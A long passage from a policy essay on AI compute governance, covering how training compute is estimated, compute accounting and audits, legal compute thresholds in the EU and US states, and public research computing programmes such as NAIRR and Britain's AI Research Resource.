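Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100 per cent, mainly because chips wait for data from memory or from one another. According to the Google researchers' table, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, or about 1.28 million seconds. Each chip had a peak speed of 125 teraFLOP (1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP) per second but achieved only 24.6, a utilisation of 19.7 per cent:

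10,000 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.197 × 1.28 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI supplied measurements of the chips' speed and power and the total number of operations, but the researchers do not list training time among these measurements. They may have calculated the 14.8 days of training time from the total, in which case the two results had to agree.

Utilisation is the weak point of this method. For large language models, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30 per cent when the real rate is unknown. For GPT-3 that would have given 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50 per cent more than the true figure. Other teams have achieved much higher utilisation than OpenAI did with GPT-3. Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft reached 43 to 52 per cent, and Google reported 56.5 per cent for LaMDA. The peak speed can also mislead. A V100 reaches 125 teraFLOP per second only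 in its specialised matrix circuits, and *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, instead used 28 teraFLOP per second for the same chip.

Epoch AI applied both methods to a handful of models, and the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. It recommends counting operations where possible, but found that software meant to measure them directly gave unreliable results for training. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) notes that researchers always estimate FLOP rather than measure them directly, and that their practices differ widely.

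### Checking declared work against available chips

Brundage and colleagues thought compute accounts could help an auditor find work that a company had not declared. If the company had much more computing power than its declared project used, the auditor could ask what the rest had been used for. The report gives no numbers.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 125 teraFLOP per second each, and runs them at 30 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds:

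10,000 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The company declares one training run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That accounts for about a third of the computation the cluster could have done. The remaining 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough for two more such runs.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed utilisation:

| Utilisation | What the cluster could do in 30 days | Share that the declared run explains |
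|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 49% |
| 30% | 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 32% |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 19% |

An auditor could avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing chip-days, which come from scheduling records and don't require guessing how fast the chips ran. But the company could then hide a second run by overstating how long the declared one took. The auditor would also have to check the chip-days against the model's parameters and tokens, which is a good reason to ask for both kinds of estimate.

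A gap also has many innocent explanations. The chips may have served customers, run small experiments, repeated a failed run or stood idle. An auditor can therefore use the comparison to decide where to ask questions, but not to prove that a hidden training run took place. The comparison also works only if the auditor knows about all the chips, including any that the company rents elsewhere.

### Proposals for governments to watch the trend

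In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments do the measuring, whereas Brundage and colleagues had written mainly about developers and auditors. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials learned about it by convening experts occasionally, rather than tracking it continuously as they did inflation or road traffic.

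Compute was a small part of this plan, which also covered research publications, performance tests, bias in products already on sale and records of harm. Officials would estimate from research papers how much compute each result had taken. They could then see which kinds of research were becoming expensive and adjust public funding to match. The potential of language models, for good and harm, was known to rise with the compute used to develop them, so a government that knew where large amounts were in use could also tell in advance who was likely to build the most capable ones. One of the suggested pilot projects would track how much of the world's AI talent, data and computing power each organisation controlled.

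Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to generally learn only what an ordinary customer could about a company, although security threats might justify sharing some internal information confidentially. This made the plan less intrusive and probably easier to adopt, but monitoring compute would depend on what companies chose to publish.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) showed how much outsiders could learn from publications. It compiled training-compute figures for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with the 15 systems used for OpenAI's 2018 trend, and identified three trends.

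| Systems | Number in the fit | Doubling time | Range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months | 1.5-fold |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months | 2.3-fold |

The large-scale group begins with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015 and consists of corporate projects that used about a hundred times as much compute as ordinary ones. This split helps explain why earlier estimates disagreed. OpenAI fitted a single trend line to both groups, which made the line steeper. The analyst Alex Lyzhov looked only at 2018 to 2020, after the jump to larger projects, and found a doubling time of more than two years.

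The large-scale trend is the least certain of the three. Sevilla and colleagues first chose the models in it by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fitted their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth among the largest models might be noise.

### Deciding what belongs in the account

Krystal Jackson and colleagues made a fuller case for standards in late 2022, in an article on CSET's website. They compared tracking compute with financial accounting, where shared principles let a business that uses several banks combine its records. Compute had no such principles, and large companies and cloud providers tracked its use in their own ways, so investors, auditors and researchers could not compare the results.

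The article made more of a business case than the 2020 report had. It argued that standard accounts would help managers control budgets and compare suppliers, and would save small companies from inventing their own systems. They would also help show how compute was distributed and identify large models that might need extra testing, because new abilities sometimes appear as models grow. The authors asked the US standards agency NIST and the international bodies ISO and IEEE to start work with companies that already had internal systems.

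Environmental reporting was another use, and the differing estimates for GPT-3 show the need for it. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* estimates that training the model emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while *Astronomia ex machina* estimates about 400. Both use the same figures for operations, chips and emissions per kilowatt-hour, but they differ on the speed of a chip, its power use and whether to include the data centre's overheads.

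Standards developed slowly, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two earlier sets of public guidelines. One came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, in 2024, and the other was an EU draft. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that industry would pay for its own ways to measure AI if governments did not build them.

*Practical Principles* proposes counting all the compute a project uses, except the compute used to create resources that were already openly available. It also excludes work done only to reduce risks to society, presumably so that safety testing doesn't push a developer over a legal limit. That exclusion will be hard to apply, because extra training can make a model both safer and more useful.

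These rules differ sharply from Epoch AI's, which count the training of the final model, including any pretraining, but not the trial runs that came before. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP on abandoned experiments, and then uses 10²³ on the version it releases. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP under Epoch AI's rules and 3 × 10²³ under those of *Practical Principles*. The larger total is a better guide to what the model might be able to do, and the smaller one to how much computing power the company used, so a law has to specify which total it uses.

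The count is further complicated by newer training methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the factor of 6 for ordinary training but counts this stage separately, at 2 FLOP per parameter to write each token, 6 to learn from it, and another 2 if the developer compares the model with a fixed reference copy. The ordinary formula would therefore miss up to 40 per cent of the compute in this stage.

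### What developers publish now

The 2020 report praised "the current norm in AI research to voluntarily share compute requirements publicly". Two years later, the developers of many leading models still followed this norm. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could list parameters, tokens and training FLOP for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training compute, so a revised version of *Astronomia ex machina* had to leave it out of a comparison of training runs.

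Other developers of closed models, whose parameters the public cannot download, have mostly kept their figures private too. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* urged researchers to resume reporting training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, explains that Epoch often has to estimate the figure because developers don't state it plainly. Developers of open models still tend to publish enough information to apply the formula. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper about multilingual training data, used it to estimate the training compute of about a dozen open models.

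| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities* |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities* |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities* |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | *ÜberWeb* |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in total | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | *ÜberWeb* |

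Qwen3-4B, a small model by current standards, took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-3 because its developer used 120 times as many tokens. A model's size has therefore become a poor guide to its training compute. Compute is also easy to overestimate for mixture-of-experts models such as Trinity Large, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Putting all 400 billion of Trinity Large's parameters into the formula would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times too much and enough to place the model above a threshold in EU law.

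### Compute thresholds in law

As voluntary disclosure declined, governments began to impose legal duties based on training compute. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the federal government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, no model had yet used that much. The order also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The government would thus have received information about both large training runs and the machines capable of them, as would be necessary for the audits proposed in 2020. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

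The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. In March 2024, CNAS counted three or four models above the threshold, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

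The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 resolve several questions raised in the 2020 report. Developers may count operations or use chip time, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. An estimate for GPT-3 based on the default utilisation rate would have fallen outside that margin, so developers who use chip time need records of actual utilisation. The total includes the compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses, and for generating artificial training data. A company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

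American states have revived the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models whose training exceeded that amount, and it explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

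These laws go well beyond the pilot that Brundage and colleagues requested, but they have not restored public disclosure. The EU requires developers to document their training compute for regulators, who can keep the figure confidential, and California does not require developers to publish it. Some researchers want governments to collect much more information. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles, capabilities and incidents.

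### The argument over thresholds

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, bases its objection to compute thresholds on incentives. US banking law applies stricter rules to banks with more capital, which works tolerably well because companies generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, and developers want to use less of it even without regulation, so a rule that depends on large totals may gradually stop covering the models it was meant for. Gains in algorithmic efficiency make this more likely.

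Developers can also improve a model without much more training, for example by letting it use more compute when it answers. This compute does not count as training compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons through a problem for 100,000 tokens, it needs a hundred times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise fail.

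Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one and acquires some of its abilities with much less computing. Suppose a large model has 500 billion active parameters and was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. It generates 2 trillion tokens, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training a model with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.2 × 10²³. The small model's total is only about a fifth of the EU threshold, including the computing used to generate the data. New York's legislature tried to address this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

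Fixed thresholds can also become too broad as training compute grows. At the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found, it grows tenfold in about 19 months for regular-scale models and 33 months for large-scale ones. A threshold that only the largest projects exceed today may cover many ordinary ones a few years later, unless legislators raise it.

Defenders reply that the threshold only has to select models for a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal analysis, treats it as a trigger for further scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations, rather than a measure of danger. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calls thresholds "a sensible first step" and warns that without them regulators would burden start-ups with rules suited to the largest companies.

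This defence is convincing for the models that go furthest beyond earlier ones, because their developers still use very large amounts of compute. It is weaker for distilled models and models that rely on long reasoning, which a regulator may never examine if compute is the only trigger. Regulators could test capabilities instead, but *The Closing Window* notes that existing tests often miss important capabilities. Testing also has to wait until a model is at least partly trained, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens.

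## Public computing power for universities and the National Research Cloud

Accounts of training compute are of limited use to outsiders who lack the machines to repeat the work. Few academics had such machines in 2020, so in their last hardware recommendation Brundage and colleagues asked governments to fund more academic computing. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) was already asking the US government for something similar, which it called a National Research Cloud. The two groups wanted similar machines for different purposes, and HAI's purpose has shaped most of what governments have built since.

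### Checking companies or keeping up with them

Brundage and colleagues wanted academics to test the claims of AI companies, since academics usually have no financial interest in the result. They gave four uses for the extra computing power:

1. **Open alternatives.** Academics could build freely available counterparts to commercial models, which were becoming too expensive for them to train.
2. **Closer testing.** Outsiders can test a company's model over the internet, but they may find more faults if they run their own copy. Some language models were already too large for a single computer.
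3. **Automated testing.** Researchers could use one AI system to search for failures and hidden biases in another, which takes a lot of computation.
4. **Compute claims.** Researchers could repeat a training run to see whether it took as much compute as the developer had reported.

Companies already donated some computing to universities, but Brundage and colleagues thought these donations were unreliable because they depended on how well each company's business was doing. Governments could instead buy cloud credits in bulk or build their own machines. The report did not specify amounts, and it acknowledged that the money would have other good uses.

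Testing models more closely and checking claims about compute require information about the models as well as chips. Outsiders cannot run their own copy of a model if its developer keeps the parameters secret, or repeat a training run without knowing the data and method. Lack of computing looked like the main obstacle in early 2020, but many leading developers now publish less, so universities would also need their cooperation.

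In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), a post dated 28 March, HAI's co-directors, the philosopher John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that federally funded university research had led to the laser, the internet and GPS. AI had begun the same way, they said, but universities could no longer do such research because they lacked computing power and large datasets. Google had recently used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena. Etchemendy and Li warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI and that too few people would share in the benefits.

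In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), Etchemendy said that nobody at a college in a state like Kansas, for example, could do this kind of research. Neither the March post nor the universities' letter to Congress listed checking companies' claims among the reasons for the cloud. A programme's purpose affects how a government should share out its machines. One meant to widen access does well if it gives thousands of people a modest amount of computing power, while one meant to check the largest models may need to give a few teams a great deal and help them get access to the models.

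### From a letter to a federal task force

HAI began its campaign in late 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), and recruited the leaders of 22 universities, including Stanford. In a letter to President Trump and Congress, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud*, they wrote that training an advanced language network cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars at commercial cloud prices. They asked for free or heavily discounted computing, expert staff to help universities use it, and better access to government data. A task force would work out the details within six months.

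Accounts differ on when the letter went out. VentureBeat reported that the universities sent it in 2019, but Etchemendy and Li wrote in March 2020 that they had decided to hold it back while university leaders dealt with the pandemic. Their account is probably more reliable because they organised the letter and were writing at the time.

In June 2020, Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill to create the task force. VentureBeat reported that more than 20 organisations backed the idea on 30 June, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The first three rent out computing power and Nvidia sells the chips, so all four could expect business from a research cloud. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, also supported the idea.

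Congress included the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in the annual defence law, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The Act paid only for a plan for the cloud. It also gave the project its lasting name, the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. That June, the government announced the members of the task force, including Li.

Stanford then ran a course in which students of law, business and engineering studied how to build the cloud. The course led to a detailed blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, by Ho, King and colleagues (2021). They disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the Act, that one of the four principal authors had done so personally, and that HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also stated that no donor had any part in the research. Their figures weighed against renting from the cloud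 companies, which is the question where these interests matter most.

### Renting or building

A government that rents computing can start quickly, pay only for what it uses and let researchers work with familiar software. If it builds its own system, it has to buy, house and power the machines and replace them after about seven years, whether or not anyone uses them. Building also takes about two years, on top of the time needed to choose a contractor. Etchemendy favoured renting, and told *Science* in January 2021 that a public supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years".

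Ho and colleagues collected several comparisons of cost, and in all of them renting was more expensive over the long term.

| Publicly or university-owned system | Rented alternative | Cost of renting, as a multiple of owning |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue University cluster, five years | Amazon | 2.7 |
| Purdue University cluster, five years | Microsoft | 3.2 |
| Purdue University cluster, five years | Google | 5.5 |
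| Indiana University's Big Red II, $10.1 million | Amazon, three-year reservation, $24.9 million | 2.5 |
| Virginia Tech clusters, five years, $15.5 million | Amazon, reserved, $136.3 million | 8.8 |
| Compute Canada's national systems | Commercial clouds | 4 to 10 |
| Summit, a US government supercomputer, in constant use for five years | Amazon, with a 10 per cent discount | 7.5 |
| Summit, with widely varying use | Amazon | 2.8 |

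The Summit estimate also shows how large a discount the government would need. If renting costs 7.5 times as much as owning after 10 per cent off, the full price is

7.5 / 0.9 ≈ 8.3 times the cost of owning

and the discount that would make the two equal is

1 − 1 / 8.3 ≈ 88 per cent

The 10 per cent discount came from a real contract between a large university and Amazon. A federal agency could presumably negotiate a larger one, but hardly that much larger. The amount of use also matters, because a renter can stop paying when demand falls. On these figures, renting at the 10 per cent discount would be cheaper than owning a machine only if researchers kept it busy less than about 13 per cent of the time. Queues at existing public systems suggest they would use it far more.

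Ho and colleagues noted that the estimate assumes prices stay fixed for five years, in a market where they change quickly, and that it may omit some costs of running a public system. Summit also cost $200 million to build, which a government must pay upfront. They therefore recommended subsidising commercial cloud use immediately while building a pilot public system to learn whether researchers would find it as easy to use.

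### Who could use it, and what data they would get

The blueprint would have opened the cloud first to principal investigators, the researchers, mostly faculty, whom a university allows to lead funded projects. Students would have used the cloud through them. Ho and colleagues rejected limiting access to AI specialists, because the specialists were concentrated in a few universities that already had good access to computing, and because researchers in many other fields were starting to use AI.

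Every eligible researcher would get a basic allowance without a competition. Those who needed more would apply, and experts would judge the applications. Compute Canada, which shares public computing among Canada's universities, already worked this way. Most of its research groups managed with the basic allowance, and 80 volunteers could review the roughly 650 requests for more within about five months. Reviewing every request in full would have taken far more work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, needed nearly 240,000 reviews a year for its ordinary grants.

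Small businesses were the hardest group to set eligibility rules for, because the country has more than 31 million of them and it would be difficult to decide which were doing research. Stanford HAI (2022) later advised against including even those with federal research grants at first, because the extra rules and logistics could delay the launch.

Sharing government data raised legal problems that providing computing power did not. After the Privacy Act of 1974, Congress deliberately left federal records spread across agencies so that no office could easily combine what the government knew about a person. The blueprint proposed levels of access, starting with data that was already public. Researchers would apply separately for anything more sensitive and study it inside a secure system. They would receive no data that could identify an individual. To persuade agencies to take part, the cloud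 would offer their staff computing time in exchange for data.

Ho and colleagues suggested starting with low-risk records, such as satellite images and weather observations. This was sensible, but it delayed access to the data that Etchemendy and Li had used to argue for the cloud, including veterans' and Medicare patients' health records.

The federal task force delivered its final report in January 2023. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources. Like HAI, the task force wanted to combine public machines with rented commercial ones. Researchers would reach them through a single website. NSF would house the programme, and an independent organisation would run it from day to day. The task force was more open to business than HAI and wanted to admit small companies that had received federal research funding.

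### The charge of subsidising cloud companies

The strongest opposition came from two research groups that study the social effects of technology. In a submission on 1 October 2021, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) asked the task force to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that for some years only the large technology companies could supply computing on the necessary scale, so a plan to make AI more democratic would pay the firms that already dominated it. They added that researchers would grow used to those companies' software, and that regulators would find it harder to act against firms on which national research depended. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

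The two groups also thought the cloud's supporters defined AI research as work with huge datasets and powerful machines, which left out the lawyers, historians and community organisations who study the harm AI does. They argued that more computing power would encourage more large models, with their biases and energy use. They wanted NSF to spend the money on scholarships, neglected subjects and forums where people affected by AI could influence its use. They also wanted the plan paused until the government had solved the privacy problems.

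Replies came from several sides:

- Google and IBM told FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR* that no company would have a monopoly if the government used several clouds.
- Writers from HAI argued in The Hill for cloud credits in the short term while the government built a public alternative. They were also answering free-market critics who wanted the government to rely on commercial clouds alone.
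- The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called most of the objections misleading or wrong, and the claims about carbon emissions exaggerated, though it accepted some of the concerns about data protection.
- Ho and colleagues conceded that the cloud would not stop power from concentrating in the industry, and said that competition law was the proper tool for that. They added that a public system would also need parts from a few dominant manufacturers.

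The companies' reply is weak, because using three large clouds instead of one prevents a monopoly but still sends all the money to large clouds. HAI's reply is better if the government does go on to build a public system. AI Now and Data & Society were too pessimistic in saying that nobody else could provide such machines, since national laboratories and universities already ran some of the largest computers in the world. But the two groups were right to worry about credits. A temporary subsidy creates users who depend on it and sellers who want it to continue, while a public system needs a large payment before it has any users.

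AI Now's co-director Sarah Myers West repeated the institute's criticism in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), after a NAIRR pilot had opened. Kak and Myers West raised the same objection to a proposal in Congress to spend $32 billion on AI research, and asked for assurances that the money would not simply strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure.

### Evidence of a compute divide

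Supporters of public computing assumed that a lack of chips was holding universities back. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed tested this in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), which introduced the term "compute divide". They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had taken off unexpectedly in 2012, so they compared who published at AI conferences before and after that year. They estimated what would have happened without this change by using a statistical method to build an artificial comparison group from conferences in other areas of computer science.

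Large technology companies and the 50 highest-ranked universities increased their presence at AI conferences after 2012, while universities ranked 201 to 500 lost ground. Ho and colleagues report that, since 2012, these companies and the top 50 universities had published five times as many papers a year at each AI conference as universities ranked 200 to 500. Companies also published more on their own, and they collaborated six times as often with the top 50 universities as with those ranked 301 to 500.

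The timing is good evidence that deep learning widened the gap. Whether computing power was the reason is less clear, because elite universities and companies also had more money, better data and more of the few people who understood the new methods. Ahmed and Wahed analysed the text of the papers and found further signs that computing power was responsible, but this evidence is indirect.

The blueprint also noted that, of the 15 systems in OpenAI's 2018 study of training compute, companies had produced 11, including all eight from 2015 onwards, and universities had produced four. But OpenAI had chosen systems that used a lot of compute, so the list favours developers who could afford it. The blueprint then compared $973 million of federal spending on non-military AI research with $80 billion of research spending by five technology companies, but the second figure covers all the companies'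 research, not only AI.

In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to join a company as a university. Ten years later, two-thirds went to companies and less than a quarter to universities. Higher salaries would explain much of this shift even if every university had all the chips it wanted.

CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies for *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). Respondents generally saw talent as a greater limit on their work than compute. Academics did not report being much more constrained by compute than people in industry. Those who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough in future.

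These results do not necessarily contradict Ahmed and Wahed. Researchers choose projects that suit their equipment, and someone who gave up on training large models years ago may honestly say that a lack of chips isn't a problem. CSET also ran its survey before the rush into large language models that followed ChatGPT. Still, the survey is good evidence that most AI research does not need an enormous computer. Academics had shown the same thing in 2021 with RoseTTAFold, an openly available counterpart to DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold.

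At the frontier the gap is not in doubt. Stanford had 300 GPUs in late 2024 and Microsoft expected to have 1.8 million, according to Kantrowitz (2024), in *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*. Suppose that all of Stanford's chips could perform 990 teraFLOP per second, the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in the number format normally used for training, and that they achieved 30 per cent of it:

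300 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

If nobody else at the university needed these machines, they could repeat GPT-3's training in about 41 days. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about three and a half years. Public computing of the kind HAI proposed would help most academics with ordinary projects, but checking the largest models by training them again would be much more expensive.

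### Why give compute and not money

In June 2021 GovAI published *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, a list of research questions collected by Anderljung and Carlier (2021). In one of them, Markus Anderljung asked why governments should give researchers computing power when they could give them money to spend on whatever they needed most. A researcher with $100,000 might prefer a postdoctoral assistant or a dataset, and usually knows better than the government which would help.

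Anderljung suggested that bulk buying might justify giving researchers computing instead of money. The blueprint's figures support this much more strongly for public machines than for credits. With a 10 per cent discount, $100,000 buys about $111,000 worth of rented computing, a small gain for researchers who lose the choice of how to spend the money. A shared public machine could provide several times as much computing for the same money, and no individual researcher could build one with a grant.

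Another possible reason to give academics computing rather than money was that their institutions or funders make it hard for them to buy enough. A funding body that readily pays for graduate students may hesitate over a million-dollar cloud bill. NSF's CloudBank programme shows that such obstacles are real and that a funder can reduce them. Researchers request cloud computing on the same form as their grant, choose among several companies and pay no university overheads on it. But these obstacles are also a reason to change the rules on ordinary grants, and money might then work just as well.

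Anderljung's main doubt was whether academics want to train large models. Companies train expensive models to improve their products and attract staff. Academics are rewarded for citations, and hiring another researcher may produce more of them per dollar than a large training run. If so, free computing would not turn universities into rivals of the big AI companies. The CSET survey is consistent with this. Large runs also need engineers to keep thousands of chips working together, and a grant of chip time does not supply those engineers. The universities had recognised this in their letter, where they asked for expert staff as well as hardware.

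He also listed benefits beyond the research, such as training people, relying less on foreign suppliers and weakening the companies that dominate cloud computing. Most of these depend on the government building its own machines, since renting them from a dominant company like Amazon may train people but would not weaken that company.

For HAI's purpose, there is a good case for giving academics computing power instead of money if the government builds the machines, but the case is doubtful if it rents them. The 2020 report's purpose, testing companies' claims, raises a different problem. This testing benefits the public more than the tester's career, so academics will tend to do too little of it whether the government gives them money or computing power. A government that wants this work has to reserve money or machine time for it.

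### Safety conditions on large allocations

Whoever gives away computing power can attach conditions to it, and the blueprint proposed mild ones. Researchers on the basic allowance would face an ethics investigation only after a complaint, while those who wanted more computing or restricted data would have to submit a statement on their project's ethical effects. Ho and colleagues chose this approach partly because nobody could review every project. They also wanted a high standard of proof before anyone lost access, since government officials would otherwise be judging academic speech.

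British researchers proposed conditions aimed more directly at dangerous AI. In 2022 the UK government commissioned the Future of Compute Review, an independent study of the country's computing needs. GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, submitted evidence in favour of tiered access. Small allocations of computing power would come with few requirements, while applicants for large ones would have to show they would use them responsibly or let outsiders examine the resulting system.

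The review, published in March 2023, recommended a national AI Research Resource. It gave only a short paragraph to the risks of large AI models and made no practical recommendation about them. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called this a missed opportunity in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review* and repeated the proposal for tiers.

Tiers are easier to introduce than regulation because a government can set terms for its own machines without a new law. But the developers of the most capable models own or rent chips and would never apply for public computing power, so the conditions would mainly affect academics, whose models are much smaller. Tiers might still be worth having as practice. Officials would learn how to review a large training project before they had to review a company's, and could discover which requirements were useless.

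Whittlestone and colleagues also thought that public computing was an indirect way to let academics examine frontier models. They wanted the UK resource to provide access to existing models through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs. The arithmetic favours them. A model the size of GPT-3 needs about 2 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token. A test with 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take

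2 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is about a ninety-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. An API does leave the company in control, since it can limit the questions, change the model or withdraw access, and the tester cannot look inside. Academics who want to study a model's internal workings still need its parameters and enough chips to run it.

### What governments have built

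NSF opened a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and about 25 companies and non-profit organisations. Congress had not provided the $2.6 billion, so the pilot relied heavily on existing public machines and donations. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia $30 million in computing and software. AI Now had complained that the programme would subsidise technology companies. In the pilot, the companies subsidised the programme instead, which cost taxpayers less but made academics no more independent of them.

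The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent, lapsed at the end of 2024, and supporters reintroduced it in 2025. The Trump administration endorsed a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR in its AI plan of July 2025, and NSF then invited bids to run an operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. That is enough to coordinate machines others provide, but far too little to build the system the task force designed.

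Britain has gone further in building public machines. Its AI Research Resource includes Dawn in Cambridge and the larger Isambard-AI in Bristol, which came fully into service in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. If researchers gave the whole of Isambard-AI to one project for 90 days, at 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed, it could perform

5,448 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

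That is slightly above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the threshold in California and New York. The government plans to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. The University of Bristol runs the machine independently of the cloud companies but depends on Nvidia for the chips, much as Ho and colleagues had predicted.

California's CalCompute remains a plan. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, called for a group of experts to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Even the planning depended on funding from the legislature. The law mentions both safe, ethical and equitable AI and wider access, so it comes closer to combining these two purposes than the original National Research Cloud did.

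The best example of public computing used as an alternative to a commercial model comes from France. In 2022 an international group of researchers called BigScience trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, and by the usual formula its training took a similar amount of compute:

6 × 1.76 × 10¹¹ × 3.66 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

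Anyone could download BLOOM and inspect it, which OpenAI did not allow with GPT-3. But BigScience used different data and did not try to reproduce OpenAI's results, so it provided an open alternative but did not test OpenAI's claims. In the United States, NSF agreed in 2025 to pay $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for scientists, which serves the same purpose at a larger scale.

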